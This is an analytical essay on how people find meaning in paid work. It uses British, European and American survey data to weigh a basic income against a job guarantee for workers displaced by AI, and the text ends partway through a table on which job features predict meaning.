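# Who finds meaning in work, and what that implies for automation policy

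## Why the meaning of work matters for automation policy

Most adults live on what they earn from paid work, and many also get things like purpose, company and social standing from it. If artificial intelligence takes over a large share of that work, governments will have to decide whether to pay the people who lose their jobs or provide them with other work. Payment is enough for people who worked mainly for the money, but it replaces only part of what people lose if their jobs also gave them something money does not buy.

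Each answer corresponds to a policy. A basic income regularly pays everyone cash, with no work requirement, although most trials so far have paid only a selected group for a limited time. Under a job guarantee, the government offers a paid job to anyone who wants one.

AI displacement, the loss of jobs or hours because AI does the tasks instead, has been small so far. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). There were 1.6 million American layoffs for all reasons in September alone, though Goldman estimates that the transition to AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The clearest sign of change is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) found that employment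 of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The paper does not claim that AI caused this gap.

### The income problem and the meaning problem

In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) distinguished two problems that a society without enough work would face. The income problem, which Susskind calls the economic problem, is how to share what the economy produces without wages, which now give most people their share. The meaning problem is how people would find purpose and direction once work is no longer at the center of their lives.

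A basic income and a job guarantee have roughly the same effect on people's incomes. A basic income pays people because they belong to the political community, and a job guarantee pays them for work that the market would not have offered. The policies differ a good deal on meaning, because a job guarantee is supposed to restore some of the purpose people found in employment, whereas a basic income leaves them to find purpose for themselves.

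In Susskind's account, the choice between a job guarantee and a basic income therefore depends on two assumptions that advocates rarely spell out: that work gives people meaning, and that other activities are a poor substitute for it. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to favor a job guarantee, and several prominent economists who argue for jobs over redistribution do so on these grounds. Rejecting either one makes a basic income look adequate, because people who got no sense of purpose from their jobs lose none when the jobs disappear, and people who can get as much from raising children, volunteering or playing in a band can replace what they lose without a public job.

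The case for a job guarantee also assumes, though Susskind does not list this, that a job the government creates would mean as much to people as the job they lost. Susskind's review of the research gives reason to doubt this, because it concludes that the link between work and meaning varies with the person, the place, the period and the kind of work. A translator who was proud of a good translation may not feel that pride in a job that exists to keep her occupied.

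Whether work gives meaning is unsettled in both economics and history. The textbook model of labor supply treats effort as a burden that people bear in return for wages, so anyone who receives the same money without working is better off. Susskind notes that economists often say the opposite in public, praising work for the structure and purpose it gives. Aristotle reports that ancient Thebes barred from office anyone who had been in trade during the previous ten years, and he himself thought the life of an artisan ignoble. Susskind does not recommend the Greek view, but it shows that a society can look for the good life outside work.

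The belief that only work can give people meaning is harder to test. When people say they find meaning in their jobs, they show that work can provide it, but not whether something else could. Nearly all the research also comes from societies with a strong work norm, the expectation that able adults of working age should have a job. In such a society, people who lose their jobs are out of work while nearly everyone else is still employed. Susskind doubts that these findings would apply to a world in which most adults did not work.

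The automation of housework in the twentieth century is a partial precedent. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson describes what happened when washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food took over much of housewives' work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that would outperform people at intellectual tasks.) At first the machines raised standards more than they freed time, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. But the work had become less necessary, and many women felt it no longer served much purpose, a complaint Betty Friedan made famous in 1963. The share of women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

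This history supports both sides. Generations of women had found purpose and dignity in family, neighbors and congregations without a wage, which is evidence against the idea that only paid work can provide them. But when machines made much of their work unnecessary, paid employment was one of the main places women looked for a replacement. They also had other reasons to take jobs, including money and independence, so the rise in employment is a poor measure of how many were looking for meaning.

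Susskind argues that a shortage of jobs would force governments to judge what work is worth to other people. Liberal political theory generally holds that the state should not favor one idea of the good life over another. As long as there are plenty of jobs of many kinds, a government can leave people to decide how much work should matter to them. Once jobs run short, a job guarantee favors employment, while a basic income favors family, community and whatever else people do with their time. A basic income could be the more neutral policy if recipients were still able to choose work, but in Susskind's scenario there are too few jobs for that.

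### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers mostly find out what work is worth to people by asking them, and the answer depends heavily on the question. Scholars disagree about what "meaning" is. Susskind lists work that serves a social purpose, work that engages a person's abilities and work that a person enjoys, and notes a further dispute over whether the worker's own opinion determines if work is meaningful. Surveys can only record that opinion, so they count work as meaningful if the person doing it sees it as worthwhile, useful or purposeful. A typical question would be "How often do you feel that the work you do is useful?"

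Three other measures often stand in for the meaning of work. Job satisfaction is how content people say they are with their job overall, including pay and conditions (e.g., "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your job?"). Life satisfaction is how people rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 (e.g., "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"). Experienced wellbeing is how people feel from moment to moment (e.g., "How stressed did you feel at work yesterday afternoon?").

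Maria, an invented worker, does night shifts in a care home. She says her work is almost always useful, because the residents could not manage without her. She gives her job 4 out of 10 because the pay is low and her manager changes the shifts at short notice. She gives her life an 8 because her children are doing well and her sister lives nearby. When asked about last night's shift, she remembers being tired and rushed, and says the best part of the day was breakfast at home.

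If machines take over Maria's job and the government replaces her entire wage, she is rid of the things she complained about and her days probably become more pleasant, but the residents no longer depend on her. Whether her 8 falls to a 6 or rises to a 9 depends on how much it came from being needed at work, and on whether she finds people who need her elsewhere. We can't predict which from what she told the researchers. A minister would expect her to be glad of the change after seeing only her job satisfaction, but would expect a serious loss after seeing only her answer about usefulness.

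Susskind cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies in which a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation or career when asked an open question about what gives their life meaning. This is probably weak evidence either that many people find meaning in work or that most do not, because people answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first, and those who talked about their children may value their jobs too.

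Stevenson's data show a similar split between measures across countries. Average life satisfaction rises closely with income, with a correlation of about 0.8 between a country's score and the logarithm of its output per person. Each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction, so a given sum does more for the poor than for the rich. But when the Gallup World Poll asked people in 132 countries whether their life had "an important purpose or meaning", those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for how religious the countries were. A Japanese government survey begun in 2024, with a 0-to-10 question about *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, did find more purpose among people with higher incomes. But the link was much weaker than the one between income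 and life satisfaction, and volunteering and taking part in community life mattered far more.

Stevenson infers that nobody should count on the higher incomes AI may bring to protect people's sense of purpose. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, agrees that a safety net can replace a job's income more easily than its contribution to happiness and meaning. The inference about money seems sound, as far as correlations go, but it does not follow that people need jobs for a sense of purpose. These questions concern purpose in life as a whole, and the Japanese result, if anything, favors unpaid activity, though the reason may be that people who already have a strong sense of purpose volunteer more.

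### Two opposite claims about elites

The people who advise governments on automation, write about it or build the technology tend to have well-paid, interesting jobs with a lot of autonomy over what they do, how and when. Susskind remarks in passing that work is central to most people's lives, "not least among those who write about this subject". Such people may misjudge what work means to everyone else. They could do so in two ways, which would push policy in opposite directions.

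According to the overrating claim, professionals and technology leaders love their work, assume that others feel the same, and so exaggerate what others would lose without jobs. Such exaggeration would lead governments to protect or create jobs that many of the people doing them would gladly give up if they kept the same income. Stevenson offers some support, suggesting that work may be more closely tied to meaning for today's knowledge workers than for anyone else, now or in the past. She also cites research in which lower-income workers reported a greater sense of purpose after they retired. But retirement is a respectable way to stop working, and a warehouse worker who enjoys it at 67 might have felt very differently about being laid off at 40.

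According to the underrating claim, professionals look at cleaning, driving or stacking shelves, see only drudgery, and conclude that anyone would be relieved to stop. This is also projection, because they are imagining how they themselves would feel in the job. Policymakers who shared this view would be too quick to give displaced workers money and nothing else. Marinescu describes a character who fits the claim well, Hirayama in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and takes pride in it. A film cannot show how many real cleaners feel as he does. Marinescu also attributes the meaning to Hirayama's attitude rather than to toilet cleaning itself. If that is right, he could perhaps take the same attitude to an allotment or a choir, and losing the job would harm him less than the underrating claim implies.

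The two claims lead to different expectations about the evidence, which are easier to describe with a few more terms. Workers with transactional motives value a job mainly for its pay and benefits, while those with intrinsic motives value it for its own sake. A reservation income is the smallest guaranteed income for which a worker would leave their job.

| Evidence | Expected if elites overrate the loss | Expected if elites underrate the loss |
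|---|---|---|
| Meaningful work by occupation, pay and autonomy | Common among professionals, much rarer in low-paid and closely supervised jobs | About as common among cleaners, carers and drivers as among professionals |
| Motives for working | Mostly transactional outside the professions | Often intrinsic in ordinary jobs too |
| Reservation income | At or below current pay for most ordinary workers | Well above current pay, or no sum would do |
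| Wellbeing after job loss | Falls little in ordinary jobs once researchers allow for lost income | Falls a lot even then |
| Trials of jobs and of cash | Cash helps about as much as a job with the same pay | A job helps clearly more |

Some rows deserve more weight than others, because how meaningful people find their work differs from how much they would lose without it. Maria, for example, could call her job useful every night and still leave it for a guaranteed income. Evidence on who would leave, on what happens after job loss and from the trials measures that loss more directly than a comparison of occupations does.

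Surveys of workers alone can't show whether elites overrate or underrate what ordinary workers would lose to automation. Researchers also have to find out what elites believe about other people's work, ideally by having them predict workers' survey answers. The meaning people find in work may not depend on status. If a nursing assistant and a telemarketer on the same wage differ more than a manager and a cleaner do, elites could be overrating the loss for some ordinary workers and underrating it for others.

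## British and European workers: meaning by occupation, pay and autonomy

In the United Kingdom, care workers find their work more meaningful than managers do, and pay barely predicts whether people find their work meaningful. Both findings come from the Skills and Employment Survey 2024, the latest in a series that began in 1986 and the first to cover meaning. In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Zhou, Davies and colleagues analyzed answers from 5,465 paid workers aged 20 to 65.

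Interviewers met 2,824 of these people in person. The others, who came from an existing survey panel and a new sample in Northern Ireland, answered online in 2023. Of the people selected for a face-to-face interview, 32% gave one. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response by sex, age, occupation and qualifications. Weighting cannot correct for differences in attitude, so if people who dislike their jobs are less willing to talk about them, the results will be somewhat too favorable.

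Respondents said how often their job made them feel that they had done it well, that their work was useful and that they belonged, choosing from never, rarely, sometimes, most of the time and always. The first question is about using one's abilities, and the second is about benefiting others. A job can use someone's abilities without benefiting others. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, someone who develops deepfake technology to spread misinformation may use a lot of skill and creativity on work that harms people. Belonging is a more doubtful measure of meaning, because a person can feel at home in a team whose work she considers pointless.

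Half the respondents felt most of the time that they had done their job well, and another 18% always felt this. Three-quarters felt their work was useful always or most of the time, and about two-thirds felt they belonged. Only 5% rarely or never felt useful, although more people express doubt in surveys about whether their job is useful to society.

### Which jobs British workers find meaningful

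To compare occupations, Zhou and colleagues scored each answer from 1 (never) to 5 (always) and averaged the three. Caring and leisure workers, who include care assistants, teaching assistants and hairdressers, came first with 4.1, slightly above "most of the time". Skilled trades came second, some way behind. Professionals, administrators and managers were in the middle. Machine operatives and workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and warehouse laborers, scored lower. Sales and customer service workers came last with 3.6.

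The half-point gap between carers and sales workers would arise if half of sales workers answered one step lower than carers on all three questions. That is a real difference, but the average sales worker still finds the job meaningful more often than "sometimes". Zhou and colleagues describe meaningful work as "highly concentrated" in healthcare, social work, education and skilled trades, which seems too strong when the top and bottom of the ranking are so close.

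Scores were highest in the health and social work, education, and construction industries, and lowest in hospitality, transport, finance, and wholesale and retail. Pay does not explain this order, since finance pays well and scored low alongside hospitality, which pays badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the order to people finding more meaning in work that visibly benefits others. The industry results also suggest that professionals' middling score is an average across different kinds of jobs, since British statisticians put nurses and teachers in the same broad group as accountants and software developers.

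Some differences held across occupations. Women were more likely than men to say they always felt useful (34% against 28%), as were workers aged 55 to 65 compared with those under 35 (36% against 25%). Self-employed people were nearly twice as likely as employees to say they always had the feeling of a job well done. Part-time workers found their work about as meaningful as full-time workers did, which is mildly encouraging for those who hope AI will shorten the working week instead of eliminating jobs. But many part-timers chose their hours, and people whose employers cut their hours might feel differently.

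### Managers' support, skills and pay

Zhou and colleagues also examined which features of a job are associated with meaning. For most features, they divided workers into three groups of similar size, from low to high, and then calculated the correlation between the feature and the meaning score. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in meaning that is associated with differences in the feature.

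| Feature of the job | Always feel useful: lowest third | Always feel useful: highest third | Correlation with meaning score | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial support | 19% | 44% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Use of skills | 16% | 42% | 0.4 | 16% |
| Task variety | 23% | 46% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Say in the organization | 28% | 52% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Task discretion (autonomy) | 25% | 44% | 0.3 | 9% |
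| Work intensity | 27% | 38% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Pay | 34% | 28% | 0.03 | 0.1% |

By this measure, a supportive manager accounts for nearly three times as much of the variation as autonomy does, and more than 250 times as much as pay. These ratios are imprecise because the published correlations are rounded, so a correlation of 0.5 could represent anything between 20% and 30% of the variation. But rounding is too small to explain the gap between pay and the other factors. The shares also can't be added together, because the rows partly measure the same thing. Managers who support their staff probably also tend to let them use their skills and decide how to do the work.

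The autonomy figures give some support to the overrating claim, since closely supervised workers are much less likely to always feel useful. But a quarter of the workers with the least discretion always feel useful, so it would also be wrong to assume that such jobs mean nothing to the people who do them.

The lowest-paid third were more likely than the highest-paid third to answer "always" on all three questions, yet their average score was slightly lower, at 3.8 against 3.9. This can happen if low-paid workers are more divided. Suppose that out of ten low-paid workers, four always feel useful, three feel useful most of the time, two sometimes and one rarely. Out of ten well-paid workers, three always feel useful, four most of the time and three sometimes. Both groups average 4, although the low-paid group has more people who answer "always". Such a division is plausible because low-paid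 work includes both care and retail, which are at opposite ends of the occupational ranking. Well-paid workers may also be more reluctant to choose an absolute word like "always", which would explain part of the pattern.

A government therefore can't use pay to identify the workers who would lose a source of meaning along with their jobs, because many low-paid workers find meaning in their work. But the weak link between pay and meaning doesn't show that money has no effect on meaning. Some people accept lower pay for work they believe in, which could hide a benefit that higher pay has for others. The weak link also doesn't show how workers would choose between higher pay and more meaningful work.

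### How occupations compare across Europe

British statisticians' broad groups hide many differences between occupations, but a finer ranking is available for Europe. *The Value of Meaningful Work* (Van der Meer and Wielers, 2024) ranks 44 occupational groups using two surveys from 2015. In the European Working Conditions Survey, 28,746 workers in 35 countries said whether they felt their work was useful and well done. In the International Social Survey Programme, 18,742 workers in 36 countries around the world said whether their job let them help other people and was useful to society. The table gives average scores out of 5 for some of the occupations.

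| Occupation | Useful work and work well done (Europe) | Helping others and usefulness to society (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 4.49 | 4.57 |
| Personal care workers | 4.45 | 4.52 |
| Teachers | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Chief executives and senior officials | 4.40 | 4.09 |
| Building trades | 4.27 | 3.77 |
| IT professionals | 4.24 | 3.66 |
| Drivers | 4.18 | 3.78 |
| Cleaners | 4.15 | 3.73 |
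| Sales workers | 4.05 | 3.72 |
| Assemblers | 3.94 | 3.52 |

Care workers were close to doctors and teachers on both sets of questions, despite much lower pay and status. Cleaners were slightly behind IT professionals on the European questions and slightly ahead on the questions about helping others and society. Senior executives ranked lower on those questions. Much of the apparent advantage of high-status jobs may therefore depend on counting personal accomplishment as meaning.

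Differences within occupations are much larger than differences between them. Van der Meer and Wielers' averages and standard deviations imply that occupational group accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the European scores. Chief executives score a quarter of a point higher than cleaners on average, but individual cleaners typically differ from the average cleaner by almost a full point. Occupational group accounts for more, about 12%, in the survey on helping others and society. Knowing only that a laid-off worker was a cleaner is therefore little help in predicting whether she took pride in the work, and only slightly more help in predicting whether she thought it helped anyone.

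This also explains a result about pay that seems to conflict with the British one. Across the 44 occupations in the European survey, average pay and average meaning were strongly correlated, at about 0.7, but among individual workers the correlation was close to zero. Averaging each occupation removes the differences between people who do the same work, which make up nearly all the variation. Surgeons earn more than assemblers and are more likely to find purpose in their work, but this pattern helps little in predicting how any one worker feels.

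Van der Meer and Wielers then compared workers with similar autonomy, skills, support and personal characteristics. Among them, those with higher incomes reported slightly less meaning, as one would expect if people gave up some pay for work they cared about. The difference was negligible in the European data, where workers with twice the income scored about 0.01 points lower. It was larger in the worldwide survey, at roughly 0.14 points between the bottom and top tenths of earners, but still much smaller than the gap between teachers and drivers.

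The high ratings for health and education have lasted. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, interviewed 36,644 people in 35 countries for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. Workers in health and education were by far the most likely to feel useful, and those in commerce, hospitality and industry were the least likely. Overall, 85% of EU workers felt useful always or most of the time, compared with three-quarters in the UK. Some of that gap may come from how people were surveyed, since all the European respondents answered face to face and many of the British ones answered online, where it is easier to admit that one's job is pointless.

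The same survey shows that useful work is often unpleasant. Health workers were the most likely to deal with angry clients and disturbing situations, and 39% of them hid their feelings always or most of the time, compared with a quarter of all workers. About one in ten had received threats. These jobs would probably rank lower on experienced wellbeing.

Managers' place in the ranking is less settled. In IDEWE's *Research* (2025), a survey by a Belgian occupational health service with Tilburg University and KU Leuven, 93% of executives and directors found their work meaningful, against 84% of higher-level employees and 75% of administrative and rank-and-file staff. Tinne Vander Elst, one of the researchers, suggests that senior staff have more autonomy and more room to develop their talents. IDEWE gives no sample size, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 18 points is large.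 Unlike the British results, it fits the idea that people at the top are unusually attached to their work.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The Belgian researchers asked about meaning as such, which could lead a director to think of her career, strategy and influence, whereas the British respondents said how often they had particular feelings at work. The Belgian respondents also said how often they felt they meant something to other people, and the gaps by sector were larger than the gaps by seniority would suggest. Among executives and directors, 66% often or always felt this way, about the same as among all workers in healthcare (66%) and education (67%), compared with 47% of people in offices and 44% in industry and cleaning.

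### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1980s on, addresses why some jobs feel more meaningful than others. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (having a say in what they do), competence (feeling capable of doing it well) and relatedness (having relationships in which people care about one another). In this account, workers have no motivation if their job meets none of these needs, work mainly for the pay if it meets them only partly, and come to value the work itself if it meets all three and its purpose matches their own values.

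Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, tested the theory on 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, using the European Working Conditions Survey from 2005, 2010 and 2015. They combined answers to the questions about useful work and work well done into a score from 0 to 100, and half the employees scored about 90 or more. They measured autonomy with questions such as whether people could change the order of their tasks, choose their methods or take a break when they wanted. For competence they used questions about skills, problem-solving and learning, and for relatedness, questions about help and support from colleagues and the boss.

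They then compared workers who differed in one of these respects but were alike in the others, and in pay, hours, occupation, education, country and much else. A worker who scored 10 points higher on relatedness scored about 1.7 points higher on meaning. The difference was 1.3 points for autonomy and 0.4 for competence. Income and benefits made no detectable difference. Workers with good career prospects reported more meaning, and those with insecure jobs or long hours reported less.

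Nikolova and Cnossen also estimated how much each factor contributed, by adding the factors to their model in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved it. Autonomy, competence and relatedness together account for about 12% of the differences in how meaningful people find their work. The abstract misstates this figure as about 60%, which is the three needs' share of the variation that the model explained, and the model explained only about a fifth of the total. Pay, benefits, career prospects, job security and hours together account for less than 3% of the differences, and pay and benefits alone for about 0.1%, much the same as pay in the British survey.

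So the three needs matter far more than pay, but the model leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Some of that is presumably random error in the answers, and some comes from personality or from details of a job that no survey covers. The theory also omits beneficence, the feeling of contributing to other people's lives, which the occupational rankings suggest is important. A care assistant can have a strong sense of beneficence even if she has little say over her shifts. *Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence*, a study of workers in Finland, India and the United States, added beneficence to the three needs and found support for all four as sources of meaning.

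After adjusting for autonomy, support and other factors, Nikolova and Cnossen found that managers saw their work as less meaningful than professionals, technicians, machine operators, and service and sales workers did. Craft workers found theirs the most meaningful. This need not conflict with the high scores of executives in the other European figures, because managers tend to have a lot of autonomy and the adjustment removes that advantage by comparing them with workers who have just as much. If the adjusted ranking is right, managers get more of their sense of meaning from autonomy than from managing itself.

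Workers who found their work more meaningful wanted to retire slightly later. According to the coefficient in Nikolova and Cnossen's results, a worker who scored 10 points higher on meaning wanted to retire about three months later. (Their text gives two and a half years, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The difference is small given that these workers supposedly have more to lose by stopping, though the age at which people want to retire also depends on their health, savings and pension.

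### Cheerful people and chosen jobs

Nearly all these findings compare two answers that the same person gave at the same time. A cheerful person is likely to describe her boss as helpful and her work as useful, and a person who has had a terrible week may deny both. The two answers will then be correlated even if the boss makes no difference to how she sees her work. Mood has much less effect on the pay people report, so the contrast between 0.5 for managerial support and 0.03 for pay is probably exaggerated, though it is hard to say by how much.

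The British score includes a sense of belonging, which a manager's support helps create, so the link between support and "meaning" is partly built in. That can't fully explain the link, because workers with supportive managers were also more than twice as likely to always feel useful.

Nikolova and Cnossen compared workers who were equally satisfied with their working conditions, which should partly account for some people being more cheerful about everything. The link between meaning and autonomy shrank by about a fifth, and the link between meaning and relatedness by nearly a quarter, but both remained clear. The true correction could be larger, because satisfaction with working conditions captures only some of a person's outlook.

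People also choose their jobs. Someone who strongly wants to help others is more likely to become a nurse, and would perhaps have found a way to do so in a shop. Nikolova and Cnossen acknowledge this and describe their results as correlations. They also followed groups of similar people across the three surveys (for example, married women of the same age, education and country) and found much the same pattern. This rules out some fixed differences between the groups but does little to account for job choice within them, because a married woman who became a nurse and one who became an accountant are still in the same group.

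Better evidence on choice comes from Estonia, although it concerns satisfaction rather than meaning. *How satisfaction varies among 263 occupations* used data on 59,000 participants in the Estonian Biobank, including detailed measures of personality. Occupation accounted for 7% of the variation in job satisfaction, and for 6% after the researchers adjusted for personality and demographic differences. For life satisfaction, the figure fell from 5% to between 1% and 2%. Personality and background therefore explain most of the difference between occupations in life satisfaction, but little of the difference in job satisfaction. Nobody has shown that meaning behaves like job satisfaction, but if it does, the high scores of carers and teachers come largely from the work rather than from the kind of people who do it.

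This uncertainty matters most for a job guarantee. If care work itself makes people feel useful, a government could offer care jobs to laid-off telemarketers and expect many of them to feel more useful than before. But if carers feel useful mainly because people who enjoy caring choose the work, a telemarketer who takes a care job because nothing else is available may well find it exhausting and no more meaningful than telemarketing.

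## American workers: income, careers and identity

In the United Kingdom and across Europe, income is a poor predictor of whether people find their work meaningful. American polls seem to contradict this. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 American workers how they saw their job, and 58% of those with lower incomes called it "just a job to get them by", compared with 17% of those with upper incomes. If that answer means they value the work only for the wage, the overrating claim is right about most low-income American workers, and cash could replace nearly everything they would lose to automation. But people can have other reasons for giving that answer, and Pew's other questions show much smaller differences by income.

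### Careers and jobs to get by

*Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* (Lin, Horowitz and Fry, 2024) reports that, given three options, half of all workers described their job as a career, 15% as a stepping stone to a career, and 35% as just a job to get by. Answers varied nearly as much by education as by income. Among workers with no more than a high school diploma, 35% called their job a career and 51% called it just a job to get by. Among those with a postgraduate degree, the figures were 75% and 14%.

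None of the three descriptions fits people who value a job that offers no advancement. Maria, the invented care worker, feels useful almost every night, but she has no prospect of promotion and needs the wages, so she would probably say she has a job to get by.

People can describe their job as just something to get by and still like it. Half of workers aged 65 and over described their job that way, the highest share of any age group. Yet 67% of them were extremely or very satisfied with it, compared with 43% of workers under 30, and only 17% said they were working mainly because they needed the money. Many of them probably have no career ahead of them and are content with that. Low-income workers are in a different position because most can't afford to stop working, but their answers may also reflect their prospects as much as their feelings about the work.

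Lower-income workers have poor job prospects. Only 54% felt they had at least a fair amount of job security, compared with 78% of upper-income workers, and 62% thought it would be hard to find the kind of job they wanted. The phrase "get by" also suggests paying the bills, so people who are short of money are more likely to choose it whatever they think of their work.

### Identity, fulfillment and respect

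Pew had asked about identity and fulfillment in a February 2023 survey of 5,188 employees, which excluded the self-employed. In *How Americans View Their Jobs*, Horowitz and Parker (2023) found that 39% considered their job or career extremely or very important to their overall identity, while 27% considered it not too important or not at all important. The table compares the two surveys. Middle income means a family income between two-thirds and twice the panel's median.

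| Answer | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income | Share of variation linked to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just a job to get by (2024) | 58% | 31% | 17% | 10% |
| Most Americans respect people who do this type of work (2024) | 33% | 42% | 54% | 2% |
| Extremely or very satisfied with the job (2024) | 42% | 53% | 54% | 1% |
| Job is fulfilling all or most of the time (2023) | 40% | 47% | 53% | 1% |
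| Job is extremely or very important to identity (2023) | 36% | 37% | 47% | 1% |

The last column is approximate because it assumes that half of workers have middle incomes and a quarter each have lower and upper incomes, which fits the averages for all workers. By this measure, income is about ten times as strongly related to whether people see their job as a way to get by as to whether they find it fulfilling or central to who they are. Despite the 11-point gap in identity, most upper-income workers do not put their job at the center of their identity, and more than a third of lower-income workers do.

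Whether people see their job as central to their identity varies more with education than with income. Among employees with a postgraduate degree, 53% said it was, compared with 34% of those without a bachelor's degree. One likely reason is that many postgraduate degrees train people for a particular profession, so someone who has spent years becoming a doctor still thinks of herself as one after her shift ends. How often people enjoyed their job, however, varied little with income. Professionals therefore seem to differ from other workers more in how much they identify with their job than in how much they enjoy it.

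How much respect workers felt from the public varied more with income than how fulfilling they found their work. About four in ten workers in retail and hospitality thought most Americans had little or no respect for people in their kind of work. But majorities at every income level said their supervisors, colleagues and customers treated them with respect all or most of the time. Low-income workers who lost their jobs would therefore lose less public standing than a lawyer would, but many would lose the company of people who treat them well.

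### Meaning in life, contribution and purpose

The gap looks wide again when people describe in their own words what makes their life meaningful. Pew Research Center's *Finding meaning in what one does* (2021) reports that 26% of American college graduates mentioned their work, compared with 11% of other American adults. The figures come from the survey of seventeen advanced economies that Susskind cites.

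The survey probably exaggerates this difference, for two reasons. It included adults without jobs, who tend to be poorer and have no current work to mention. Graduates may also have written fuller answers. In some countries they were more likely to mention hobbies too, and Americans with higher incomes mentioned travel more often (6% against 2%). Even among American graduates, nearly three-quarters did not mention their work when asked what gave their life meaning.

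In 2025 YouGov asked 1,122 American adults, all volunteers from its online panel, about work. Of those with jobs, 62% said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world and 20% said it did not. Workers with more education and higher family incomes were more likely to say it did, though YouGov does not publish the size of the difference. Workers who spent at least half their time on email and meetings were more likely to think they contributed (64%) than those whose jobs involved neither (53%), which doesn't fit the idea that pointless jobs are typically office jobs.

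YouGov also asked how many American jobs make a meaningful contribution. Among workers who thought their own job did not, 52% said that only some jobs or none did, compared with 29% of those who thought theirs did. Workers seem to be projecting their view of their own job onto others, though pessimistic people could simply take a dim view of both. The group who thought their own job made no meaningful contribution is also small, at most about 220 people, because it is only a fifth of the workers.

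Gallup and Stand Together surveyed 4,475 working adults in August 2025. They built a Work Purpose Index from three questions about whether people feel their work contributes to something important, has a positive effect on others and gives them a sense of purpose in their daily tasks. Kemp reports in *Purposeful Work Boosts Engagement, but Few Experience It* that 45% said they worked primarily for pay and benefits, and only 18% said their job had a purpose they personally believed in. Another 12% said their job let them pursue a purpose outside work.

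Kemp gives no breakdown by income or education, so these figures cannot show whether low-paid workers are more transactional than others. Transactional motives seem to be partly a response to the jobs available, because 30% said their ideal job would have a purpose they believed in. Even among workers with a strong sense of purpose, 41% were looking for another job or watching for openings, compared with 68% of those with little.

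### Why income matters in some surveys and not in others

These polls and the European surveys measure four different things. Usefulness is whether people think their work benefits anyone. Purpose is whether the work gives them a reason to do it that they care about. Identity is how much the job shapes their sense of who they are. Career prospects are whether they expect the job to lead to something better, or already consider it their profession.

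Income should matter least for whether workers feel their jobs are useful. An office needs cleaning whatever the cleaner earns, and the cleaner can see the result. Income should matter most for career prospects, because better pay is much of what people mean by a career. Identity and purpose should fall in between. A job is more likely to become part of people's identity if it requires long training or gives them status, and such jobs tend to pay well. But people can find purpose in feeding patients or teaching small children for modest wages.

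YouGov asked about contributing to the world, which is similar to being useful but harder to claim. A bus driver may be certain that his passengers need him without believing that he contributes much to the world. In *What Work Means* (2024), the anthropologist Claudia Strauss gives an example of how much wording can matter. Only about a third of American workers count as "engaged" in Gallup's workplace survey, which is based on agreement with demanding statements such as "I have a best friend at work". But when Gallup asked about job satisfaction directly, an average of 11% said they were dissatisfied.

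Americans might still differ from Europeans in how much class shapes the meaning of work, but two comparisons suggest that the survey questions affect the results more than the country does. The first is between two surveys of Britons. Pay barely predicted meaning in the Skills and Employment Survey 2024, but when Pew asked an open-ended question about what gives life meaning, 28% of Britons with incomes above the median mentioned work, against 11% of those with lower incomes.

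The other comparison comes from the American Working Conditions Survey, which the research organization RAND modeled on the European one. De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti (2025), in *What is Meaningful Work?*, measured meaning with the two European questions, on useful work and work well done, and a third on personal accomplishment. Before adjustments, workers who scored one standard deviation higher on meaning earned about $23 less a month, or roughly 0.5%. The true difference could range from $100 less to $53 more. Americans who were asked European-style questions therefore showed the same pattern as Europeans.

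Differences in who took part explain less. Pew recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, while YouGov relies on volunteers, yet Pew's career question still produced the widest gap by income. How researchers define income may matter more. Pew groups workers by family income, whereas the British and European researchers mostly used each worker's own earnings. A part-time shop assistant married to a surgeon would count as upper-income in Pew's data but low-paid in the British data. She has little reason to say she works to get by, because her family would manage without her wage.

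Low-paid workers would therefore seem to have almost as much to lose from automation as professionals in a survey about feeling useful, but much less in a survey about careers. Both results can be right, because automation would deprive more professionals of a career and an identity, while a care assistant or a school cook may lose just as strong a sense of being useful.

### Which features of a job give it meaning

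De Schouwer and colleagues also used the American data to estimate how jobs come to feel meaningful. They modeled meaning the way economists model a factory's output, with four inputs: social impact, autonomy, competence and relatedness. Social impact, which corresponds to beneficence, is how often people feel that their work has a positive effect on society. The European data that Nikolova and Cnossen used did not include it.

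More than 1,600 workers answered at least two of the survey's four rounds between 2015 and 2018, so De Schouwer and colleagues could compare each worker's answers across years. A lifelong tendency to be cheerful about everything therefore cannot explain the results. The table shows how much meaning rose, in standard deviations, when an input rose by one standard deviation.

| Input | Rise in meaning | 95% confidence interval |
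|---|---|---|
| Social impact | 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Autonomy | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.72 |
| Relatedness | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Competence | 0.02 | −0.94 to 1.06 |

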